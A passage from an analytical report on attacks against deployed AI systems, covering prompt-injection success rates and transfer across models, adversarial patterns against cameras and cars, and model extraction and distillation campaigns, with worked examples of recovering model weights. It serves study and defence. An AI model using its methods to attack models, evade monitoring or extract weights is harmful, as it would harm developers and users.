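| Components that may correct it | Search | Memory, other sensors, the driver | Filters, limited permissions, requests for approval |
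| Cost of a failed attempt | A lost game | Someone may notice the altered object | Often one ignored message, sometimes a blocked account |
| How the attacker learns of success | The score | By watching the car | Only if the result is visible or reaches the attacker |

The rows on private trials, failed attempts and learning of success can largely be settled by argument, but the other rows depend partly on facts that have to be measured.

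### Access and practice

The ring attack in Go shows that attackers do not always need privileged access. Kellin Pelrine learned it from game records and, as Wang and colleagues note, used it without access to the victim's weights or network outputs. Keeping a system closed therefore gives limited protection once someone has published an attack on a similar open one.

RAND's own results also weaken the claim that attackers need a lot of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who trained a surrogate on separately gathered data, and guessed the network's design wrongly, still cut it to 18%. They caution that the pictures were very uniform, which may have made the surrogate unusually close to the target. Tests on real products are needed to measure how good a surrogate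 outsiders can build.

An attacker who has a copy of the model, or a good surrogate for it, can test attacks in private. The monitors that Eykholt's team tested work only where the defender can see the queries, so they cannot detect trials run on a downloaded model.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing the developer's report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in early 2026, reported that a prompt injection attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, it had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attack would have succeeded in nearly all cases within 30 attempts, so some cases evidently resist repeated attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

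A low success rate can also understate the risk from attackers who practise in private. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that 13 models read. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. These rates include every failed draft, whereas an attacker who drafts in private can send only a version that has already worked. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the GPT and Claude models they had originally worked against, at least half worked again.

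### Updates, failures and feedback

Between updates, a deployed system is as fixed as KataGo was. An update protects the system only if it removes the weakness or happens to disrupt the attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model on a known example is easy. But they admit that attacks designed to hide something are hard to discover.

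Some developers now search for attacks themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent before outsiders exploit them. The company continuously trains updated models against this attacker, according to a statement quoted by ITPro. Frequent retraining gives the agent an advantage over the frozen KataGo, but its value depends on how far each fix generalises. RAND's more recent *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) is less optimistic than the 2022 report. It finds that many weaknesses in generative AI are only partly patchable and can persist across model versions.

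The risk of being caught protects a deployed system mainly when the attacker has to practise on it. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) argues that queries that a security system flags are far worse for an attacker than ordinary ones. Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries, but *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that earlier stealthy attacks sent millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is also expensive. Someone who practises on a private copy avoids both problems and risks exposure only in the final attempt. That risk is considerable for someone altering a road sign but small for someone emailing from a throwaway account.

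Failed public attacks are therefore weak evidence of safety. Willison (2026) warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still break into an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent and equally skilled, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about 1 in 2,000.

Whether attackers can tell that an attack worked depends on their goal. Someone who tricks an email agent into forwarding messages will see them arrive, but someone who tricks it into hiding a message from its user may never find out if it did. On a road, an observer can see a car brake but may not know why. Poor feedback makes it hard to improve an attack on the live system, though this matters much less to an attacker who has already perfected the attack elsewhere.

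### Where deployment helps the attacker

Deployed systems also have weaknesses that a Go program lacks. Every point on a Go board is empty, black or white, and the rules limit what an opponent can do. Roads have no such limits, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) mentions pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. An email can contain any text, so a developer cannot test everything an attacker might send.

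Unlike KataGo, a deployed system may also be mediocre at some of its tasks. One of RAND's models often labelled the Jeep a building even when no pattern was present. It was a research model working on unfamiliar terrain, but its errors show that an attacker may only need to find an ordinary mistake and trigger it at a chosen moment.

Finally, every copy of a system shares its weaknesses, and different systems may share them too. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. The 44 attacks in their test set that had beaten it succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attack developed against one company's system can therefore threaten customers of companies that the attacker never studied.

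### Noise and correction

Noise protects software agents much less than vehicles, because planted text reaches the model unchanged. An attacker may still not know what else the agent is reading. Contestants in the competition saw the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks made in a single turn. For vehicles, the 2017 sign experiments show that alterations made for one view tend to fail from others. An attacker can design for many views, but only trials with real sensors can show how well that works.

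Other components are just as hard to judge in the abstract. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that designers of self-driving cars must already cope with missed stop signs, because signs blow over and detectors make mistakes. A car that copes with occasional random misses could still fail if an attacker keeps it from detecting the stop sign at a dangerous junction.

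Extra sensors help only if the software combines them well. Zhang and colleagues examined a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Nobody had attacked the car, and it carried a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so the researchers warn that a simple majority vote among sensors may not be enough. Only tests of a whole vehicle can show whether it would catch an error caused by an attacker.

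## The view that attackers prefer cheaper methods, and the record of incidents

An attack can work on a deployed system and still take more effort than it is worth. Many professionals who defend such systems believe that attackers take the easiest route to their goal, and that this route rarely involves machine-learning theory.

### Knocking over the stop sign

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that attackers would prefer easier methods. They examined the attacks that researchers had used to justify their work and asked whether anyone with the stated goal would choose them. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could design a subtle alteration to it, but that takes expertise and may not work on a passing car. Knocking the sign over is easier and works in any light and from any angle.

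They applied the same reasoning to face recognition and cheque fraud. An impostor at a guarded entrance has to fool the guard as well as the camera, so a good prosthetic disguise is better than glasses that fool only the software. A cheque altered so that a machine misreads the amount will fail as soon as a bank teller looks at it, so ordinary forgery is more attractive.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers regularly fool statistical models, but with large, obvious changes, because their audience does not mind. Spammers misspell the words that filters look for, and people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters. The more than fifty defence papers that the researchers reviewed assumed instead that the attacker receives an input at random and may change it only slightly. The researchers looked for a real product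 whose attackers would need a change too small to notice, and could not find one.

Some attackers can keep trying ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. As an example, the paper collects pictures that people posted after fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. One picture showed a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The researchers also tested the network that was then best at resisting small changes to handwritten digits. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, and half the time they needed no more than about six tries to fool the network.

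Most of this argument rests on scenarios that the paper describes as sketches. Ian Goodfellow's co-authors held that a model that makes more mistakes is generally easier to attack, but he replied that it matters more whether a mistake is easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. That distinction weakens the stop-sign example, because knocking over a sign affects one junction, while a flaw shared by every car of the same model could be exploited at many.

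### What security practitioners found

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group that included researchers from Meta and the antivirus company Norton, supplied some data in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient here is a list of how much a model's error would grow if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who has the gradient can calculate an effective change instead of guessing.

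Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems causing harm, and found no incident that came from an adversarial example. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning program that looks for web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. According to the researchers' conference slides, the vast majority of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. A small subset that they examined more closely used tricks that have been known for decades.

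This sample can't show whether attackers compute gradients, because it consists of pages the detector was unsure about. A skilled attacker would aim for a page that the detector confidently accepts, and the analysts would probably never have seen such a page.

The researchers also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The early layers block attacks that depend on many attempts, often without any machine learning, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict is also not immediate, so a spammer may get no usable feedback. This example supports the view that attackers have to beat a whole system, but it describes a defence and includes little about what attackers try.

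Their last case was a 2021 contest in which participants altered phishing pages to get past a detector without changing how the pages looked. CUJO AI, the security company that supplied the detector, describes the rules in *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021). The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Contestants are not criminals, but the result suggests that the number of queries is a poor measure of cost when people's time is expensive. Researchers rarely measure that time. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending models at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

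Apruzzese and colleagues concede on their poster that real attackers might compute gradients, but that nobody can yet prove they do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder computing gradients. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese's team for this claim, so it does not add a new search for evidence.

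### Robotaxis: protests, a prank and vandalism

In the summer of 2023, members of an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis run by Cruise and Waymo. Each car flashed its lights and stayed put until someone removed the cone. An NPR report, KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, counts dozens of such incidents and describes one in detail. A reporter from Mission Local followed the group on a July night when it targeted three cars. The group wanted publicity before a state vote on expanding the service. Waymo called the protest "vandalism", according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*.

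The protesters needed to know only that the cone worked. It is not clear why it did, since neither company answered NPR's questions about it. The cone may have confused a learned model, or the software may have correctly detected an object on the hood and followed a cautious rule. Ziwen Wan, who studied open-source driving software at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that cars stop for harmless objects partly because developers make them very conservative. If that explains the cones, the protesters exploited a reasonable policy rather than a model error.

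In July 2025 Riley Walz, a software engineer known for pranks, gathered 50 people on a dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered a Waymo at the same time and didn't get in. Waymo charged each of them a $5 no-show fee, or $250 in total (SFist, 2025). According to Fortune (2026), the pile-up led Waymo to disable rides until the next morning, and Bedigan (2025) reports that the shutdown covered the immediate area. Walz called the prank a "DDoS" (distributed denial of service), in which many requests at once overwhelm a service. It exploited the booking system and required no knowledge of how the cars drive. Much of the story rests on Walz's own account.

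Other people have simply attacked the cars. A crowd destroyed a Waymo in San Francisco in February 2024, and Fortune (2024) could not determine whether the crowd acted out of malice or a celebration got out of hand. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) recounts that San Francisco police arrested a man in 2025 and prosecutors charged him with felony vandalism over four incidents. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested another man in July 2026 after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo.

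None of these attackers fooled any software, but the lack of a driver can still make an attack worse. Barmann describes a passenger who sat in a stationary Waymo for about ten minutes in May 2026 while two people shattered the windshield. He could not honk or get customer service to move the car. A human driver could have honked and might have driven away.

### Hiding a car from roadside cameras

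Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read licence plates and record a car's make, colour and other features for the police. Their software chooses what to record without human approval, though the cameras are not fully autonomous because people decide how to act on what they report. In 2026 the software became the target of a public attack on a learned model.

Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, spent about a year developing printed patterns that confuse vision software. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* reported that he ran 31.7 million digital tests and used AI throughout. He found it easy to beat any single model but hard to find one pattern that beats several. In August he and Donut Media, a car-video company, covered a Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas.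 "We proved it was effective," he said in a statement quoted by TechSpot. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reported that the camera saw the car but did not classify it as one, and cautioned that this was a single test.

The video that followed was less impressive. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera's software was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car with the body wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. The wrap also makes the car very easy for people to recognise.

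Swearingen had some commercial interest in this hobby demonstration, having been raising money for a line of patterned clothing at the time. The people who ran the test also published the result. It does suggest that an outsider can fool a commercial product's model without its maker's help, though few drivers would accept what the method required.

Most opponents of the cameras use simpler methods than adversarial patterns. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) reports that people have sawn them down, painted them, shot at them and driven into them. NPR reviewed local news and found cases in at least 36 states. One man in Minnesota blocks a camera a few times a week by holding up a sign on a long pole. Others have gone to their city councils. DeFlock, a campaign group, says that at least 100 cities have switched off such cameras or cancelled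 contracts. That is a far larger effect than any adversarial pattern has had.

However, these methods do not all serve the same purpose. Sawing down a camera protects everyone who drives past, but it is a crime that the police will notice at once. A wrap that worked would hide only one car, but the camera would still appear to be working. Gilmer and colleagues dismissed a similar idea, a licence plate designed to fool traffic cameras, because a misread plate would only send the photograph to a human reviewer. That objection is weaker here because there may be nothing to review if the software never registers a vehicle.

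### Trading bots and military drones

The case with the most money at stake involved cryptocurrency trading bots. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged two MIT-educated brothers with fraud and conspiracy to launder money. The indictment alleges that in April 2023 they took about $25 million in about 12 seconds from traders who used bots. These bots watch for other people's pending trades on the Ethereum network and place orders around them to profit from the price change. According to prosecutors, the brothers studied how the bots behaved, offered trades the bots would respond to, and used a flaw in separate software to change the transactions after the bots had committed to the trades.

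The bait resembles an adversarial policy because it relied on knowing how particular opponents would respond. The rest was a conventional software exploit. Bots of this kind generally follow rules that programmers wrote, so the attack probably did not fool a learned model. The defence argued that the brothers had outwitted predatory traders in a market with few rules. Their first trial ended in a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury could not agree on a verdict, and prosecutors asked for a retrial.

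Armies interfere with each other's drones on a much larger scale. In a 2023 report for RUSI, a British defence institute, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, partly to Russian electronic warfare. Jamming blocks a drone's radio link to its pilot or the satellite signals it uses to navigate. It does not deceive a learned model, and many of the drones it brings down are remotely piloted.

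Decoys are closer to adversarial examples, but they often deceive people rather than software. The Washington Post reported in 2022, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after drones spotted them. However, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that Russian crews had laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft, and that many computer-vision models then struggle to recognise a plane. If so, the tyres are an adversarial example made from scrap, though there is no public evidence that they ever saved an aircraft.

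| Case | Kind | Did it fool a learned model? | How well attested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones on robotaxis, 2023 | Protest | Unknown | Reporters watched it happen |
| Mass booking of robotaxis, 2025 | Prank | No | Mainly the organiser's account |
| Smashed robotaxis, 2024–2026 | Vandalism, motives often unclear | No | Videos, arrests and a passenger's account |
| Wrapped car, 2026 | Hobby demonstration | Apparently, with the windows covered | Video by those who staged it |
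| Damaged and blocked cameras, 2026 | Protest and crime | No | News reports from 36 states |
| Trading bots, 2023 | Alleged crime | Probably not | An indictment, with no verdict at the first trial |
| Jammed drones | War | No | Widely reported, with rough figures |
| Decoys and tyres | War | Possibly, in the case of the tyres | Officials' statements |

The attacks on Go programs and road signs were research, so they do not belong in this table. The remaining incidents largely fit the practitioners' view. Only the people behind the car wrap clearly studied how learned models work in order to fool one, and they had no illicit aim.

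### Why the record is incomplete

The public record is good evidence that crude attacks are common, but weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary malfunction. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled across the city with no attacker involved. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that too many cars had needed remote help at once. In 2023, two years before the prank, dozens of robotaxis had mistakenly gathered in a residential cul-de-sac on their own, according to the NPR report. Someone who did not know about the prank could easily have taken it for another such failure.

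Ordinary errors can hide attacks on cameras too, because a few deliberate misreadings would be hard to notice among many accidental ones. Anderson cites a 2024 analysis in which a California police department found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent.

The companies also hold most of the evidence and may have reasons not to share it. Waymo refused to give the passenger in the May 2026 attack the video his car would have recorded. Barmann says the police could not seek a warrant for it unless the company wanted to press charges. If footage of people breaking a windshield is this hard to get, outsiders have little hope of learning that someone quietly fooled a perception model. Investigators would need both the sensor data and the version of the software that processed it to establish that.

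The record also overrepresents attacks that attract publicity. Protesters, pranksters and hobbyists want people to know what they did, whereas thieves do not. Even Walz's prank made the news only in October, three months later, when he posted about it. The AI Incident Database and NPR's count of damaged cameras both depend heavily on press coverage, and a sawn-off pole is much easier to photograph than a classification error. If only 1% of attacks on models became public, the chance that none of 100 attacks would appear in the record would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

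### Few attacks, or few targets worth attacking

Attacks may also have been rare because attackers had little to gain. When the cone protests began, Waymo had about 100 cars on San Francisco's streets at any one time, and nobody could make much money by confusing them. Attackers have made sustained efforts where automated systems guard or handle something valuable. Spammers have worked to evade filters for decades, and the brothers accused of robbing the trading bots allegedly planned for months.

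Apruzzese and colleagues argue from economics, and the same economics show when their conclusion would change. If success is worth V to an attacker, a method that works with probability p and costs c has an expected profit of pV − c. A skilled method (s) therefore beats a crude one (k) when

(p_s − p_k) × V > c_s − c_k

Suppose a crude attack costs $100 and works half the time, while a skilled one costs $50,000 and works 90% of the time. With these invented figures, the skilled attack becomes the better choice once success is worth more than about $125,000. That threshold falls if defenders get better at stopping crude attacks. Attackers can also reach it more easily when they can reuse an attack, as they could with a pattern that reliably fooled Flock's software.

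The skilled work behind an attack may also be getting cheaper. The poster by Apruzzese and colleagues quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that engineering a tool to produce many varied attacks is the expensive part of a criminal attack, and that the optimisation is cheap. AI can now do some of that engineering, as Swearingen's project illustrates.

Military drones may become more tempting targets because jamming gives armies a strong incentive to build drones that can finish a mission without a radio link. A drone that finds its own target depends on a vision model, which an enemy would want to fool. Attacking a language model may already be the cheaper method. Companies have reported organised campaigns to copy their models by distillation, and planting an instruction for an email agent can require no equipment beyond an email account.

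## How much outsiders can learn by querying a deployed system

The Go attackers could run KataGo's network on any position because KataGo is free to download. Many companies instead keep their models on their own servers and sell only the answers. Those answers can still be enough for model extraction. How much an outsider can rebuild depends mainly on the size of the model and on how much each answer reveals. There is much less evidence on whether the rebuilt model helps anyone attack the original.

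### Solving for the weights

With a very simple model, an outsider can calculate every weight. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of an event. (An API is an interface through which programs send requests to a service.) The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a fixed number called the bias, and turns the total z into a probability p. With two inputs:

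z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Anyone who knows p can work backwards to the total, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a service answers 0.50 for the input (0,0), 0.88 for (1,0) and 0.27 for (0,1). Each answer gives one equation:

- At (0,0), b = ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0.
- At (1,0), w₁ + b = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 1.99.
- At (0,1), w₂ + b = ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −0.99.

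So the bias is 0 and the weights are about 2 and −1. The outsider can work out that the service would return 0.73 at (1,1) without querying it. A model of this kind with n inputs has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy a logistic regression model hosted by Amazon that classified handwritten digits.

Less precise answers reveal less about the weights. An answer of 0.88 could stand for anything from 0.875 to 0.885, which puts the first weight between 1.95 and 2.04. If the service answers only "yes" or "no", the outsider learns much less from each query and can never learn some things. For example, weights of 4 and −2 would produce the same yes-or-no answers as 2 and −1. But Tramèr and colleagues found that hiding the probabilities does not prevent harmful extraction, because an attacker can still find where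 the answers change.

This approach does not scale to large neural networks. Each layer transforms the output of the one before it, so an answer depends on many unknown weights multiplied together, and no simple formula separates them. An outsider also cannot recover some details from answers alone, such as the order of units in a layer, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves every answer the same.

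Researchers have nevertheless copied small networks almost perfectly, apart from such rearrangements. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered a network with 100,000 weights using about 3 million queries, or about 30 per weight. At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights would need 3 trillion queries, and the method was designed for a much simpler kind of network than a modern language model.

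### Recovering one layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovers only the last layer of a model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The earlier layers condense the text so far into a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies that list by a large table of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. There are usually far more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in the list, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

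Suppose a tiny model condenses any text into h = 2 numbers, a and b, and its last layer turns them into scores for a vocabulary of five tokens: a, b, a + b, a − b and 2a. An outsider who has two lists of scores, neither a multiple of the other, can produce every other list by combining them. The outsider can therefore find h by counting how many lists are independent. The same lists also reveal the last layer's table of weights, except for an unknown mixing of its h columns.

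The researchers recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found h for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, but did not publish the value because OpenAI asked them not to. They estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

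With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, ada's last layer has roughly 51 million weights, a large number to recover for $20. The result proved that a commercial API can leak exact information about a model's internals, but it did not give an outsider a working copy to practise on, because a language model cannot run on its last layer alone.

### Copying behaviour

Someone who wants a working copy can ignore the weights and imitate what the system does. They record the victim's inputs and outputs, then train a network of their own to respond in the same way. If o_t is what the victim observed at step t and a_t is the action it took, the usual method looks for a policy q that minimises

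−Σ log q(a_t | o_t)

This sum is small when the copy assigns high probability to the actions the victim chose. The copy does not need the same design as the victim.

Outsiders learn less from a system that reveals only its actions than from one that reports probabilities. Suppose a car's policy brakes with probability 0.51 in one situation and 0.99 in another. If the car brakes both times, a bystander can't tell that the probabilities differ. Seeing whether the car brakes provides at most one bit of information, while a probability given to two decimal places can provide up to about 6.7 bits.

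The bystander also lacks most of the training data. Wu and colleagues describe a policy's recorded behavior as a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Someone at the roadside can film a car's actions but has to guess what its sensors recorded and wait for interesting situations to come up.

Small errors also add up when a copy has to act on its own. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second and picks the same action as the victim 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it matches the victim for 30 seconds is 0.99^300, or about 5%. After its first error, the copy may reach a situation that the victim never encountered, so the recordings don't show what the victim would do there. An attacker with gray-box access can query the victim to find out, while a bystander has only the recordings.

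Language models are much easier to imitate, because a customer can ask almost anything and an answer can run to thousands of words. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A rival can learn more from these steps than from the answer alone, so companies increasingly hide them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this hidden text "protected reasoning".

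### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The current dispute is over companies training on a rival's outputs without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

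MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of that total. According to Anthropic, the campaigns concentrated on coding, software tool use and reasoning as an agent. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, which would let it train its own model on Claude's judgements. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Although an update can disrupt an attack that depends on a particular flaw, it also gives anyone copying the system's abilities a more capable model to copy.

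In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had been running a distillation campaign against Claude since April, with nearly 29 million exchanges spread over 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic considered it the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

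The accusations grew in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including distillation. The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that seven labs were accused, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* attributes 151 million queries to Alibaba. That is about five times the June figure, but the two figures may cover different periods, so the increase does not show how fast the copying grew.

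OpenAI published its own account on 30 September. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the company noticed suspicious activity on 1 July. It recorded 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. The campaign was far smaller than those Anthropic described, but the users sought protected reasoning, which may be worth more per exchange than ordinary answers. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot.

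| Disclosed in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Scale, according to the accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges |
| September | Anthropic | Seven labs | 151 million queries by Alibaba |
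| September | OpenAI | Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 prompts in two days |

The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a campaign that sent over 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini model. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

### Replies, and what outsiders can check

The accused companies have said little in these reports. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but does not report a reply. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that distillation is a common technique and that the accusations are meant to hold back China's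 progress.

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's commerce ministry rejected similar US allegations on 9 September, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds. The ministry also called distillation a neutral technique that developers use widely.

That last point is not a defense against the complaint about fake accounts, but the evidence for that complaint comes almost entirely from the accusers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can count the exchanges on their own services, decide which look like distillation and trace the accounts. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

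Anthropic has explained its reasoning more fully than OpenAI has. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its public product plans. It also says industry partners had observed some of the same activity. Outsiders cannot check most of this, but the claims are specific enough that the accused companies could dispute them. According to Johnson, OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons".

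Even if the counts are right, they measure how much text the copiers collected, not how much they gained from it. If each answer averaged 1,000 words, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 150 million words, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 13 billion. Developers train large models on trillions of words, but a small amount of well-chosen text can help a lot late in training, when they are teaching a model particular skills.

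In written testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, saw strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation to extract abilities from American models, but called it "far from the only factor" involved. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before restricting access to models. The distillation campaigns are good evidence that outsiders can collect a very large number of answers from a closed system, but weaker evidence about the quality of the resulting copies.

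### Giving away less

Defences against extraction mostly try to recognise copiers or make each answer less useful to them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), explains that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This is the same claim, since a 10- to 100-fold drop is a cut of 90 to 99%.

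If that range applied to a campaign of 29 million exchanges, between 290,000 and 2.9 million would remain. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic can also count only the distillers it recognises, and a count of reasoning tokens does not cover what rivals learn from final answers. A better test would be to train models on the data that still gets through and measure how much they improve. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective straight after distillation fail once the copier trains the model further.

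OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, treats the copying of exact reasoning as a cyber safety problem. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises the results. In OpenAI's training experiments, models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than models trained on summaries, even after a little further training by trial and error. In an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a large improvement, but real attackers may try methods that the test left out.

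Withholding information from people who might copy a system also withholds it from customers. O'Shei, who works on AI and robotics, argues that users need to read an agent's reasoning because it often contains the first sign that the agent is going wrong. Tramèr's example already involved this trade-off, since an honest customer may want to know whether the service's confidence is 51% or 99%.

### Why a useful copy may be a poor practice target

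Someone planning an attack needs a copy that fails where the original fails, and a copy that does the same job well may not. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a copy's accuracy (how often it is right) from its fidelity (how often it gives the same answer as the original, including wrong answers).

A copy with high fidelity can still miss many of the weaknesses that an attacker is looking for. Suppose the original gets 50 of 1,000 test inputs wrong, and the copy agrees with it on 970, a fidelity of 97%. The 30 disagreements could all be among the original's 50 mistakes, in which case the copy would miss 60% of them.

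Distillers make the problem worse by collecting only the behaviour they want. Interconnects, an AI researcher's newsletter, describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged" in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, with big gains in some abilities and much smaller ones in others. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Their copies of ChatGPT picked up its style but closed little of the gap with it on tasks that the training data barely covered. Distillers in 2026 have far more data, but they still have to choose what to collect.

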